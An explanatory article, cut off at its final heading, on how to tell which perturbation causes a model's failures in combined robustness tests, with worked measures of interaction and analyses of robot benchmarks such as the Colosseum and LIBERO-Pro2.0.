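# Finding which perturbation causes a model's failures in a combined robustness test

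## What a combined test shows and what it leaves open

Robustness testing checks whether a machine-learning model still succeeds after a perturbation, which is a defined change to the input or surroundings that leaves the correct answer or the goal of the task the same. Examples include typos in a question, blur on a photograph, and a small shift in the camera beside a robot. A tester measures how often the model succeeds on a set of items with known answers, such as exam questions, photographs or chores for a robot arm, then perturbs the items and measures again. The usual score is the fraction of items on which the model remains correct after the change, as defined in *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026).

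Perturbations tend to occur together in real use, so many robustness suites include several and report a single percentage. A pooled suite applies one perturbation to each item and averages the results, while a stacked suite applies several to the same item at once. The difference matters a great deal for finding the cause of the failures, but a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone which kind of suite produced it.

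### Pooled and stacked suites

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a combined robustness test for robots from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. They tested seven vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Each perturbed attempt had one of 22 perturbations at one of three severities. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 92.5% of clean attempts and 48.64% of perturbed ones. Because each attempt was labeled with its perturbation, Chen and colleagues could break the perturbed result down by perturbation, and they found that the loss was very uneven. Under a distractor instruction, which adds competing text to the command, the model kept 0.4% of its clean success. Under the other language perturbations, it kept about two thirds.

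Labels that identify each variant's perturbation let researchers break down a combined score, even for a suite they didn't design. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model succeeded on 80.03% of 10,030 variants from an earlier suite, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). It then groups the individual outcomes by category and finds 83.86% success when the instructions changed. Three tasks had conflicting success labels, but the total would be 80.01% if all three were counted as failures and 80.04% if all three were counted as successes. *LIBERO-Plus* also reports scores that vary by category. OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% overall, but 31.9% when the robot started in an unusual pose and 93.3% when the background changed.

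*RoboSeed* cautions that comparing categories of perturbation does not establish causality, because the categories differ in difficulty and composition. A model equally sensitive to robot pose and background would fail more often on pose if the test changed pose drastically and background only slightly. The pooled total also depends on the mix of perturbations. In *LIBERO-MOR*, ten of the 22 perturbations act on vision and two on the environment, so vision has five times the weight, regardless of how often a robot would meet each kind in use. No attempt combines two perturbations, so regrouping the results cannot show their joint effect.

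A stacked suite applies every perturbation to every item. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark of language models, uses one for its core robustness test. The test puts the whole text into lowercase, contracts phrases such as "it is", tries to misspell each word with probability 0.1, and replaces each space with one to three spaces. The stated reason for combining these changes is that one composite test takes fewer model runs than testing every perturbation separately on every item. But every item then has the same four labels, so sorting the results by label only reproduces the overall score. The amount of misspelling varies between items, which gives weak evidence about its effect, but it also depends on each item's length and vocabulary.

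A combined test may pool prompts that each have one perturbation instead of stacking several on the same prompt. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested code-writing models on prompts with character-level, word-level and sentence-level changes, and on a mixed set. They write that the mixed setting "lacks isolation of individual effects", and they examined the character-level changes more closely. But they describe perturbing each training example with one method. If they made the mixed test set the same way, it is a pooled suite, and labels recording each prompt's perturbation would be enough to separate the results.

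### Four explanations of one drop

Suppose a language model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, but only 60% after a tester adds typos, paraphrases the wording and changes the layout all at once. Each of these three perturbations can be on or off, which gives eight combinations, or configurations. The tester has run only two of them, all off and all on. The table shows four possible sets of success rates, in per cent, for the other six.

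| Perturbations on | One culprit | Equal drops | Harmful pair | Partial offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Typos | 60 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Paraphrase | 90 | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| Layout | 90 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Typos, paraphrase | 60 | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| Typos, layout | 60 | 70 | 90 | 75 |
| Paraphrase, layout | 90 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| All three | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The top and bottom rows are the same in every column, so the two results fit all four accounts equally well. But the accounts call for different repairs. A perfect spelling corrector in front of the model would bring success back to 90% if typos alone cause the drop, or if typos and paraphrase do harm only together. It would bring success to 70% if the three drops are equal, and to 80% in the fourth column. Restoring the original layout would change nothing in the first and third columns. In the fourth, it would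 lower success to 55%, because the new layout was helping by 5 points.

All four patterns are plausible, so a tester has no good reason to assume any one of them in advance. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues for nearly equal drops in language models, where different types of perturbation look largely equivalent, like various ways of injecting noise. ToRR, a benchmark built on tables, likewise has no consistently dominant perturbation. The distractor instructions in *LIBERO-MOR* look much more like a single main cause, at least for two of the seven models. Arif and colleagues illustrate the harmful pair with a lane-detection system that copes with fog and with motion blur separately but fails when it meets both. There is less evidence for a perturbation that helps on average. Liu and colleagues found that one code model, after fine-tuning on clean data,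 solved 13.8% of unaltered problems and 14.3% of perturbed ones, but a half-point gain on 161 problems is too small to rely on.

### Four measures of blame

Running more configurations helps, but the question of which perturbation is to blame then splits into several questions. Here y(S) is the success rate when the set S of perturbations is on, ∅ is the set with none of them, and N is the set of all k.

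The single-perturbation drop is the fall in success when perturbation i joins otherwise clean inputs:

d(i) = y(∅) − y({i})

The leave-one-out gain is the rise in success when i leaves the full stack:

g(i) = y(N without i) − y(N)

The main effect is the average change from switching i on, taken over all 2^(k−1) settings of the other perturbations:

m(i) = average over every S without i of [ y(S with i) − y(S) ]

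A harmful perturbation has a positive drop, a positive gain and a negative main effect.

The interaction is whatever part of a joint effect the separate effects fail to predict. For two perturbations on the additive scale, with the others off, it is

I(i, j) = y({i, j}) − y({i}) − y({j}) + y(∅)

and a tester who has every configuration can average the same quantity over the settings of the others. In the "harmful pair" column typos and paraphrase have single drops of zero and an interaction of 60 − 90 − 90 + 90 = −30.

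The first three measures agree when one perturbation does all the damage by itself, but otherwise they can disagree. A fifth way of filling in the eight rows, with the same first and last values, is an example: 90% clean, 75% with typos, 90% with paraphrase, 80% with layout, 70% with typos and paraphrase, 75% with typos and layout, 60% with paraphrase and layout, and 60% with all three.

| Measure, in points | Typos | Paraphrase | Layout |
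|---|---|---|---|
| Single-perturbation drop | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out gain | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Main effect | −10 | −10 | −12.5 |

Typos rank first by single drop and paraphrase ranks first by leave-one-out gain, but each looks harmless on the other measure. Layout has the worst main effect, which is the mean of four changes: −10 points on clean input, 0 with typos already present, −30 with the paraphrase present, and −10 with both. The most negative interaction is between paraphrase and layout, at −15 points averaged over the third perturbation. On the same basis, typos and layout interact at +15, and typos and paraphrase at 0.

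These numbers are all correct. Typos lower the score on a clean question, but they lower it no further once the question has been paraphrased and its layout changed. Paraphrasing lowers the score only when the layout also changes, and then by 20 points. The single drop is the right measure for someone who expects users to send questions with one fault each. Someone who knows that all three faults will be present, and can remove one, needs the leave-one-out gain. The main effect assumes that each of the other perturbations appears independently half the time, which may or may not match actual use.

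The single drops total 25 points, the leave-one-out gains 25, and the main effects 32.5, so none of them adds up to the 30-point drop either. Shapley values, a rule from game theory, divide the drop into shares that do add up. The mismatch is worse in the "harmful pair" column, where typos and paraphrase each have a leave-one-out gain of 30. Reading those gains as shares would attribute 60 points to a 30-point drop.

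### Two scales for "no interaction"

The interaction formula assumes that when combining perturbations does no extra harm, their separate losses add up. In the "equal drops" column, each perturbation lowers the score by 10 points, so the predicted score for the stack is 60%. The stack's actual score is also 60%, so the interaction is zero.

But each perturbation alone also leaves the model with 80/90 of its clean success, so one could equally expect all three together to reduce success by that factor three times, to 90 × (8/9)³ = 63.2%. The same 60% is about 3 points below this multiplicative prediction. A combined score of 62% would be above the additive prediction of 60% but below the multiplicative one, so whether the perturbations seemed milder or more severe together than apart would depend on the scale.

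Arif and colleagues use a third version, multiplying the success rates themselves. Independent perturbations with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should then give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 together. This matches the proportional rule when clean success is 100%. When clean success is lower, the product counts the model's ordinary failures once for every perturbation. For the "equal drops" column it predicts 0.8³, or 51.2%, which makes the observed 60% look better than expected.

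The right scale depends on how the perturbations cause failures. Losses add if each perturbation breaks a separate group of items, whereas the proportions left intact multiply if each breaks a fixed fraction of the items that survive the others. Adding losses can also predict impossible results. If four perturbations each lower a 90% success rate by 30 points on their own, the predicted combined rate is −30%. Any real result would then show a large "positive interaction" only because success rates can't fall below zero.

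The choice of scale also matters when comparing models. Liu and colleagues report relative degradation, which is the drop in score divided by the clean score. On their mixed perturbations, StarCoderBase-1B fell from 15.3% to 3.0% and DeepSeek-Coder from 49.4% to 20.2%. DeepSeek-Coder lost more points (about 29, compared with about 12), but StarCoderBase-1B had the larger relative degradation (80%, compared with 59%). Anyone who claims that perturbations interact, or that one model is more fragile than another, therefore has to say which scale they are using.

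### Why this item failed, and why the average fell

Everything so far concerns averages over a suite, but a developer looking at one wrong answer wants to know what made the model fail in that case.

The natural test is to take a failed item, remove one perturbation at a time, and see whether the model gets the right answer again. Sometimes removing only one of them restores the right answer, which identifies the cause. On other items, the typos and the paraphrase would each have caused the failure alone, so removing either one changes nothing even though both are at fault. On still others, the failure needs all three perturbations, so removing any one restores the right answer. A drop in the score for the whole suite combines all these kinds of items. It can also hide answers that changed from wrong to right. On a test with 100 questions, a fall from 90 correct to 60 might mean that 30 right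 answers became wrong, or that 40 did while the 10 originally wrong answers became right.

In real tests, a perturbation often corrects some answers while making others wrong. Tran (2026) describes an example in *perturber*, a software tool that applies one text perturbation per call. An edit that swaps easily confused words changes around fifty answers on each model tested, but its net effect on accuracy is near zero. A tester who saw only the average accuracy would conclude that the edit does nothing.

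The scoring rule in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* deals with half of this. For n items and a set of transformations T, it takes the worst result on each item and then averages:

robustness = (1/n) × Σ over items i of [ minimum over j of the score on T_j(x_i) ]

The set always includes the unaltered item, so the model gets credit for an item only if it answers correctly both before and after the change. Items it gets right only after the change earn no credit, and the gap between accuracy and robustness is exactly the share of items that went from right to wrong. The gap is a good measure of how often the model breaks, but it doesn't show which of the four stacked edits caused the failures.

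In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) ran each robot model from the same 400 starting states in the LIBERO tasks, first under six perturbations separately (camera, lighting, robot pose, sensor noise, errors in carrying out commands, wording of the instruction) and then under all six together at the same settings. They call a result an emergent failure if the model passes all six separate tests but fails the combined test, and a compensated success if it fails at least one separate test but passes the combined test. These results shift the average in opposite directions. In one condition they balanced so closely that the net difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although 29.0% of the starting states had changed outcome. The highest rate of change in any condition was 34.5%. For one model under mild perturbations, 75% of the failures in the combined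 test were emergent.

Their matched runs also separate two things that a product of averages confuses. Call S_indep the product of the six success rates, S_conj the share of starting states that pass all six separate tests, and S_sim the share that pass the stack. Then

S_sim − S_indep = (S_conj − S_indep) + (S_sim − S_conj)

The first bracket depends only on whether the separate perturbations make the model fail on the same states or on different ones. The second is the change caused by applying them together. The paper's small made-up example has six states, and three of the perturbations each make the model fail on a different one. The product of the separate pass rates is (5/6)³ = 0.579, the share of states that pass every separate test is 3/6, and the share that pass the combined test is 2/6. The first bracket therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between the product and the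 combined pass rate.

Some of these models act partly at random, so an outcome can change by chance. Sawada and Kasahara reran those models independently, and the rates of emergent failure and compensated success stayed within a few percentage points. This supports the rates, but any particular flipped outcome could still be due to chance, so a developer who wants the cause of one failure has to run that item several times in each configuration. The design also tests only eight of the 64 possible configurations of six perturbations: the clean run, the six single perturbations and the full stack. It therefore can't identify which combination caused an emergent failure, which could be any pair, a larger subset or all six.

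### The number of tests

Testing k perturbations one at a time takes k + 1 configurations, counting the clean one. Adding every pair brings the total to 1 + k + k(k−1)/2. Testing every combination, which statisticians call a full factorial design, takes 2^k.

| Perturbations (k) | Clean and singles | With all pairs | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 29 | 128 |
| 14 | 15 | 106 | 16,384 |
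| 22 | 23 | 254 | 4,194,304 |

With three perturbations, there is little reason not to test every combination. Tran's catalogue has 68 perturbations. Testing them singly and in pairs takes 2,347 configurations, and testing every combination takes about 3 × 10²⁰.

These counts assume that a perturbation is either on or off. With L severity levels besides "off", there are kL singles, L² × k(k−1)/2 pairs and (L+1)^k configurations in the full set. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) ran the full set for four perturbations with five severities each, or 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations, on each of four benchmarks. Its image benchmark has 10,000 pictures, so testing one model meant classifying almost 13 million altered images. Severity is hard to leave out because a model can tolerate a perturbation at one strength and fail badly at another. In *LIBERO-MOR*, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its clean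 success under the mildest motion blur, 28.6% under the middle setting and 2.2% under the strongest.

The order in which perturbations are applied can matter too. In Tran's example, putting "hello world" into title case and then merging the words produces "HelloWorld", but reversing the steps gives a different result. If order counts, a configuration with j active perturbations becomes j! different tests. For three perturbations with five severities each, Arif and colleagues count 216 tests without regard to order and 916 with it.

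Each configuration needs enough items, and enough repeats of each item where the model's output varies. *LIBERO-MOR* runs 200 attempts per configuration, from 40 tasks with five random seeds each. Its 22 perturbations at three severities, plus the clean case, make 67 configurations and 13,400 attempts per model. Adding every pair of perturbations at every combination of severities would bring the total to 2,146 configurations and 429,200 attempts per model.

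Measuring an interaction takes more configurations than measuring a drop, and more attempts at each. With 200 independent attempts per configuration and success rates near 80%, the difference between two configurations has a standard error of 4 points. A pairwise interaction combines four success rates, which raises the standard error to about 5.7 points, so an interaction of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Running every configuration on the same items usually reduces these errors. Otherwise, halving them takes four times as many attempts. A tester can run only some of the configurations, but this risks aliasing, where two effects always vary together in the chosen configurations and the data cannot separate them.

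## The Colosseum: fourteen separate tests and one with many changes at once

Few suites test the same perturbations both separately and together. An early one is *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), in which Pumacay, Singh and colleagues tested simulated robot arms on 20 tasks, from closing a laptop lid to emptying a dishwasher. They applied 14 perturbations one at a time and then all at once, and published each model's success rate on each task, so anyone can check how well the separate results predict the combined one.

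The Colosseum compared five models. Four were trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, all in unperturbed scenes. Two of these, PerAct and RVT, work from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. The other two, R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP, add a small trainable network to an image encoder pretrained on real-world pictures or video. The fifth model, VoxPoser, had no training on the tasks and uses a language model to write code that guides the arm.

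### How the scenes change

Six perturbations change the color, texture or size of an object in the task. Three apply to the target, the object the robot handles (a wine bottle, for example), and three to the receiver, such as the rack the bottle goes into. Another six change the light, the table's color, the table's texture, the walls or the camera position, or add unrelated objects as distractors. The last two change an object's friction or mass.

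When a perturbation is on, the simulator draws its value at random, for example from 20 colors or 213 textures, so its severity varies. The range also differs between tasks. A basketball can shrink or grow by 25%, but a hockey stick only by 5%. The average effect of size therefore depends partly on how far the designers let each object vary.

The combined condition applies every perturbation that the task allows. Opening a drawer, for example, involves no receiver to perturb, and the simulator cannot retexture some complex objects. The combined condition therefore includes eight perturbations when the robot closes a box and as many as 14 when it scoops up a cube with a spatula. The evaluation has 235 test sets of 25 episodes, or 5,875 episodes per model, with one training run and one evaluation seed.

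### Relative drops and the ranking of causes

According to the abstract, success falls by 30 to 50% under the separate perturbations and by more than 75% when all are applied together. These are relative drops, since PerAct succeeds in only 34.5% of clean episodes and could not lose 75 percentage points. Averaged over the 20 tasks, its success falls to 7.2% in the combined condition, a relative drop of 79%. RVT falls from 43.6% to 6.4% (85%), R3M-MLP from 2.9% to 0.6% (79%) and MVP-MLP from 3.4% to 0.8% (76%). PerAct and R3M-MLP have the same relative drop, but PerAct loses 27 points and R3M-MLP loses about two.

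The paper's text is less accurate than its tables. It gives PerAct's combined score as 6.4%, which is the average of RVT's results, and describes the fall as "28.1% lower" when the difference is in percentage points. It also reports a loss of at least 75% for every model, but the score of VoxPoser, which could do only two of the tasks, rises slightly from 5.4% to 6.0%.

The next table shows the change in average success, in points, for the two models that succeeded often enough without perturbations for the change to be informative. A perturbation that doesn't apply to a task is counted as no change for that task.

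| Perturbation | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|
| Table texture | −11.3 | +1.6 |
| Target color | −10.5 | −17.6 |
| Distractors | −7.4 | −24.8 |
| Light color | −5.4 | −9.6 |
| Target texture | −4.6 | +1.0 |
| Table color | −4.1 | −13.6 |
| Receiver color | −3.2 | −7.8 |
| Target size | −2.5 | −6.2 |
| Receiver size | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| Friction | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| Receiver texture | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Mass | −1.2 | −0.6 |
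| Wall texture | −1.0 | +2.8 |
| Camera position | +1.9 | −1.4 |

The Colosseum lists distractors, target color and lighting in its abstract as the most damaging perturbations. Distractors and target color are near the top for both models. Lighting is fourth for both, behind table texture for PerAct and table color for RVT. With 25 episodes per task, the difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the order of neighboring rows is uncertain. The range of 30 to 50% doesn't fit every row either. Changing the walls lowers PerAct's success rate by 3% relative to its clean rate, while distractors lower RVT's by 57%.

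Camera position has little effect on either model. Pumacay and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction step, because neither model learns directly from the captured image. They also tested PerAct on four of the tasks with a physical arm, where a new target color cut success by 82.6% and a new target size raised it by 4.3%. Color also mattered more than size in simulation.

### Predicting the combined score

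The separate results give an additive and a multiplicative prediction for the success rate in the combined test. PerAct's clean success rate is 34.5%, and the 14 perturbations change it by a total of −54.2 points, so the additive prediction is 34.5 − 54.2 = −19.7%. The multiplicative prediction uses the fraction of clean success that remains under each perturbation. The product of these fractions is 0.170, so the prediction is 0.170 × 34.5 = 5.9%.

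| Average success, % | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.5 | 43.6 |
| Additive prediction | −19.7 | −36.0 |
| Multiplicative prediction | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Measured with all perturbations | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Later papers describe the combined condition as having 12 perturbations, excluding friction and mass. Leaving those two out changes PerAct's predictions only slightly, to −16.7% and 6.4%.

Both additive predictions are below zero, so the apparent surplus (27 points for PerAct) is not evidence that the perturbations offset one another. Both models come within about 2 points of the multiplicative prediction. Pumacay and colleagues conclude that the perturbations have "some degree of compounding effect". That is right if it means that the harm accumulates, but the averages show no sign of more harm than the separate tests predict.

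The results for individual tasks are less orderly. PerAct succeeds 60% of the time at getting ice from a fridge. Only two of the eleven perturbations that apply to this task lower that rate on their own. Changing the target's texture lowers it to 56%, and changing the table's texture lowers it to 40%. Subtracting both losses from 60% predicts a success rate of 36%, but with all the perturbations applied at once, PerAct succeeds in only 4% of episodes. The exact gap is uncertain because the samples are small, but changes that seem harmless alone appear to do serious damage together in this task.

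On other tasks, PerAct does better than the multiplicative prediction. It scores 80% on closing a laptop lid, where the prediction is 58%, and 44% on putting meat on a grill, where the prediction is 17%. Those two tasks supply 86% of its combined score. The predicted and measured averages therefore match closely partly because errors cancel, and a tester who relied on that match would miss the shortfall on the fridge task.

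### The floor effect

A success rate cannot fall below zero, so a perturbation can barely lower the score of a model that already fails almost every time (a floor effect). R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP each have no successes on 15 of the 20 tasks in clean scenes, so no perturbation can lower those results. PerAct does better in clean scenes, but it also fails every episode of 15 tasks when all the perturbations are applied together.

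On the spatula task, PerAct succeeds in 76% of clean episodes, 16% with a new table color, 8% with a new table texture, and none with all 14 perturbations. Once the table texture has changed, the other 13 perturbations can lower success by at most 8 percentage points. Restoring the original table color while keeping the other perturbations might therefore not raise success at all. A leave-one-out test would then make the color change look harmless, even though it lowers success by 60 points on its own.

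Zero successes in 25 episodes is also an imprecise measurement. A model with a true success rate of 10% would produce that result about 7% of the time. The combined condition can't distinguish a combination of perturbations that leaves a little ability from one that leaves none, so it can't rank combinations by severity on most of these tasks.

A tester can raise a very low combined score by using milder perturbations or a stronger model. One experiment in the paper strengthened PerAct by training it on demonstrations with all the perturbations on. Its combined score rose by 21.1 points, to about 27.5%. At that level, removing one perturbation could produce a visible gain. The score was still 7 points below the original model's score without perturbations, and Pumacay and colleagues infer that the perturbations make the tasks inherently harder as well as less familiar.

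### The missing configurations

If each perturbation is either on or off, the main benchmark runs 16 of the 16,384 possible configurations: one with no perturbations, 14 with a single perturbation, and one with all 14. It tests none of the 91 pairs and none of the 14 configurations that leave out just one perturbation. For the fridge task, the data therefore show a joint effect but not which perturbations produce it. A new table texture and light color might be enough to cause the failures, or it might take five changes together.

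A side experiment tested two pairs of perturbations and one set of four on a single task, sliding a block to a target. Over 50 episodes each, success was 24% with distractors and a new target size, 64% with distractors and new lighting, and 36% with all three plus a new table texture. The experiment was meant to compare these combinations with realistic scenes such as a workbench and a dining table. Without matching clean and single-perturbation results, the numbers can't show how the perturbations interact.

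Computing time explains some of the omissions better than others. Evaluating one model took two to three days on four graphics processors. Leave-one-out tests would need no more test sets than the single-perturbation tests did, so adding them would at most double the computing time. Testing all the compatible pairs would take about 1,000 test sets, or eight to 12 days at the same speed. The full factorial for the spatula task alone would take 16,384 test sets, about 70 times as many as the entire evaluation, or roughly five to seven months.

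### Costs on physical robots

Physical robots can't run faster than real time, and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OA-WAM*, tested three policies, or robot-control models, on a small arm under eight conditions, each changing one factor. Five conditions used a task of placing a named cup on a tray: a moved camera, a new starting pose, a lookalike cup, a partly hidden target and a different tablecloth. The other three repeated the camera, starting pose and tablecloth changes on a second task, picking the right one of three identical cups. With 20 trials per policy and condition, this took 8 × 3 × 20 = 480 trials, on top of those in unchanged scenes.

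The large effects are clear at that sample size. On the tray task, the paper's own policy succeeded 19 times out of 20 both in the unchanged scene and with the lookalike cup, while a rival policy, Fast-WAM, fell from 17 successes to nine. When the camera was moved, the paper's policy lost four successes and Fast-WAM lost seven. When the tablecloth was changed, Fast-WAM lost one and the paper's policy lost none, a difference too small to mean anything.

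Measuring the joint effects of every pair of these conditions would have taken another 780 deployments, and testing every combination would have taken 2,400 in total, including the unchanged scenes. Even then, with 20 independent trials per configuration and success near 75%, the estimated interaction between two conditions would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points. Testing one factor at a time was a sensible use of 480 trials, but it leaves the combined effect of a moved camera and a lookalike cup unknown.

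### The case for reporting each factor

In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) argue for analyzing each factor instead of relying on one holistic score. They tested perturbations on 12 of their benchmark's 80 simulated household tasks. Averaged over all perturbations, the success rate of each of their three models fell by only 2 points. But language changes lowered success by 6 to 8 points, visual changes raised it by 3 or 4, and changes to objects hardly mattered. The average alone would make the models look robust and hide their consistent weakness with reworded instructions.

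Part of Li and colleagues' criticism is that *LIBERO-Plus* treats language as a single category. They divide it into five kinds of rewording, such as naming an object by its function or adding irrelevant background. They attribute the visual gains partly to variation between evaluation runs.

Reporting results for each factor separately still doesn't measure how the factors interact. The benchmark also varies clutter, and obstacles in the robot's path lowered success by 9 to 13 points on the full set of tasks. The perturbed episodes took place in both clean and cluttered scenes, so they could show whether rewording lowers success more in cluttered ones, but the main table of perturbation results averages the two kinds of scene, which hides any such difference.

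### Later scores on the same benchmark

*BridgeVLA* (2025) describes a model that surpassed the 2024 scores. The model averaged 64.0% over 12 single perturbations, ordinary task variations and the combined condition, 7.3 points above the best earlier method.

The combined condition has remained much harder. In *Hyperbolic Multiview Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a new method raised the average over the perturbation settings from 35.6% to 47.5%, and the combined score from 5.3% to 11.2%. The combined score gained half as many points as the average, but it doubled while the average grew by a third, so which improved more again depends on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. At 11.2%, the combined score is also still close to zero.

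*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) removes much of the computing constraint by moving the benchmark to a simulator that runs many scenes in parallel. It has 28 tasks, with 200 episodes for each task and perturbation, and an evaluation now takes less than half a day. It still pairs separate tests with one combined condition, but its four new language perturbations complicate the combination. One paraphrases the instruction, one replaces it with an instruction for another task, one substitutes random words and one removes it. No episode can include all four, and the last three take away the information the robot needs to know its goal.

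## LIBERO-Pro2.0 and VLA-GAUGE: changes that are mild alone and severe together

The main Colosseum benchmark contains no pairs of perturbations, so it cannot show whether a robot that copes with two changes separately fails when they are combined. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests ten pairs and ten triples as well as the single perturbations. In three of these combinations, success falls to about 12%, although each change alone leaves it near 70% or higher. That would be a very large interaction, but other details in the data suggest that problems with the test scenes may explain the drop.

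The benchmark has 42 perturbations. Twenty-two are static changes made before the robot starts, such as moving the camera or repainting an object. The other 20 begin during the attempt, such as a target that shifts while the arm reaches for it. The evaluation uses eight tasks, two from each of the four LIBERO suites, such as putting chocolate pudding in a basket or two moka pots on a stove. The benchmark's training data exclude these tasks, although a model's pretraining data may include them.

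Without perturbations, the 17 policies succeed in 63.8 to 98.5% of attempts. Their average success rates range from 33.9 to 71.2% under the static perturbations and from 35.3 to 81.8% under the runtime ones. Changing the control timing leaves nine policies with no successes, whereas paraphrasing the instruction makes little difference to most of them.

### The weakest-single gap

Five policies also faced the combinations: OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, Anchor-Align, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy. To summarize the results, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* defines a weakest-single gap. For a policy m and a combination C, with p as the success rate, it is

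Δ_m(C) = p_m(C) − min over c in C of p_m(c)

A gap of −20 means that the combination lowers success 20 points further than its most damaging member does alone.

The paper warns that a negative gap does not by itself show that two perturbations interact, because independent perturbations also cause more failures together than either does alone. If two perturbations each lower a policy's success from 90% to 72%, the multiplicative prediction for the pair is 57.6%, which gives a gap of −14.4 points even without an interaction.

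*LIBERO-Plus* uses a different gap for pairs, the covariance between the two on/off settings among successful attempts. Write s₀₀ for success with neither perturbation, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for success with one, s₁₁ for success with both, and T for the sum of the four. The covariance then simplifies to

(s₁₁ × s₀₀ − s₁₀ × s₀₁) / T²

This is zero exactly when the multiplicative prediction holds, so it doesn't mistake ordinary accumulation for an interaction.

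One of the pairs that made the success rate collapse combines perturbations S09 and S13. S09 changes the clearance by altering the shape of an object or container and the position from which one has to go into the other. S13 changes the color, texture or shine of the target or receiver, but not its physical properties. The policy π0.5 succeeds in 93.3% of unperturbed attempts, 70.0% with S09 alone, 92.5% with S13 alone, and 12.5% with both.

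The multiplicative prediction for the pair is 93.3 × (70.0/93.3) × (92.5/93.3) = 69.4%, and the additive prediction is 69.2%. The weakest-single gap is −57.5 points. The covariance is −0.074, where the lowest possible value is −0.25.

The paper's caveat matters little for a difference this large. S09 makes π0.5 fail in 30% of attempts and S13 in 7.5%. Even if they always caused failures in different attempts, π0.5 would still succeed in 62.5% of attempts with both applied. Something about the combined condition must account for the other 50 percentage points of failures.

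### The full set of combinations

The table gives success rates in per cent. Codes beginning with S are static perturbations, and codes beginning with D are runtime ones. The last column gives π0.5's success rate, averaged over the four suites, when only the most damaging perturbation in the combination is applied.

| Combination | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Anchor-Align | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy | π0.5, worst change alone |
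|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S11 lookalike objects, S15 camera position | 30.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 50.8 | 0 |
| S09 clearance, S13 appearance | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 12.9 | 70 |
| S19 image quality, S21 paraphrase | 82.9 | 86.3 | 82.5 | 5.8 | 85.4 | 92 |
| S08 object size, S22 table texture | 82.5 | 80.8 | 73.8 | 76.3 | 80.4 | 81 |
| S11 lookalike objects, D01 target moves | 7.9 | 56.3 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 50 |
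| S09 clearance, D13 gripper timing | 12.5 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 70 |
| S15 camera position, D18 dropped object | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D02 receiver moves, D18 dropped object | 0.0 | 22.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 66 |
| D03 receiver blocked, D19 arm displaced | 60.0 | 73.8 | 67.5 | 73.8 | 80.8 | 22 |
| D18 dropped object, D20 restated instruction | 0.0 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
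| S11 lookalike objects, S21 paraphrase, D01 target moves | 7.1 | 56.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 24.6 | 50 |
| S13 appearance, S15 camera position, D18 dropped object | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| S09 clearance, S22 table texture, D13 gripper timing | 12.5 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 12.1 | 70 |
| S13 appearance, D02 receiver moves, D18 dropped object | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66 |
| S13 appearance, S22 table texture, D09 lighting | 80.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 92 |
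| S10 clutter, S18 robot calibration, D06 distractors move | 83.8 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 91 |
| S11 lookalike objects, S22 table texture, D07 camera moves | 81.3 | 31.7 | 12.9 | 23.8 | 85.4 | 16 |
| S19 image quality, S21 paraphrase, D14 repeated commands | 84.6 | 85.0 | 81.3 | 6.3 | 85.4 | 83 |
| S08 object size, S13 appearance, D17 failed grasp | 69.6 | 80.0 | 52.5 | 76.3 | 63.8 | 81 |
| S14 scene contrast, S21 paraphrase, D18 dropped object | 0.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 66 |

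Many combinations do little extra harm. All five policies succeed at least 73% of the time when the target's size and the table's texture both change. Degraded images alone reduce FastWAM's success rate to about 10%, and adding a paraphrase lowers it only a little further, to 5.8%. Three combinations include the camera change that alone reduces π0.5's success rate to zero, so the other changes in them can't lower it further.

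For π0.5, the large losses all involve either the clearance change (S09) or D18, which takes the object out of the robot's grip during transport and puts it somewhere the robot can reach. π0.5 succeeds about 66% of the time with D18 alone, but only 17.5% of the time when the instruction is also restated, even though restating it does no harm alone. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* concludes that neither robustness to individual changes nor the ability to recover from them reliably carries over to combinations.

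### Infeasible or faulty scenes as a rival explanation

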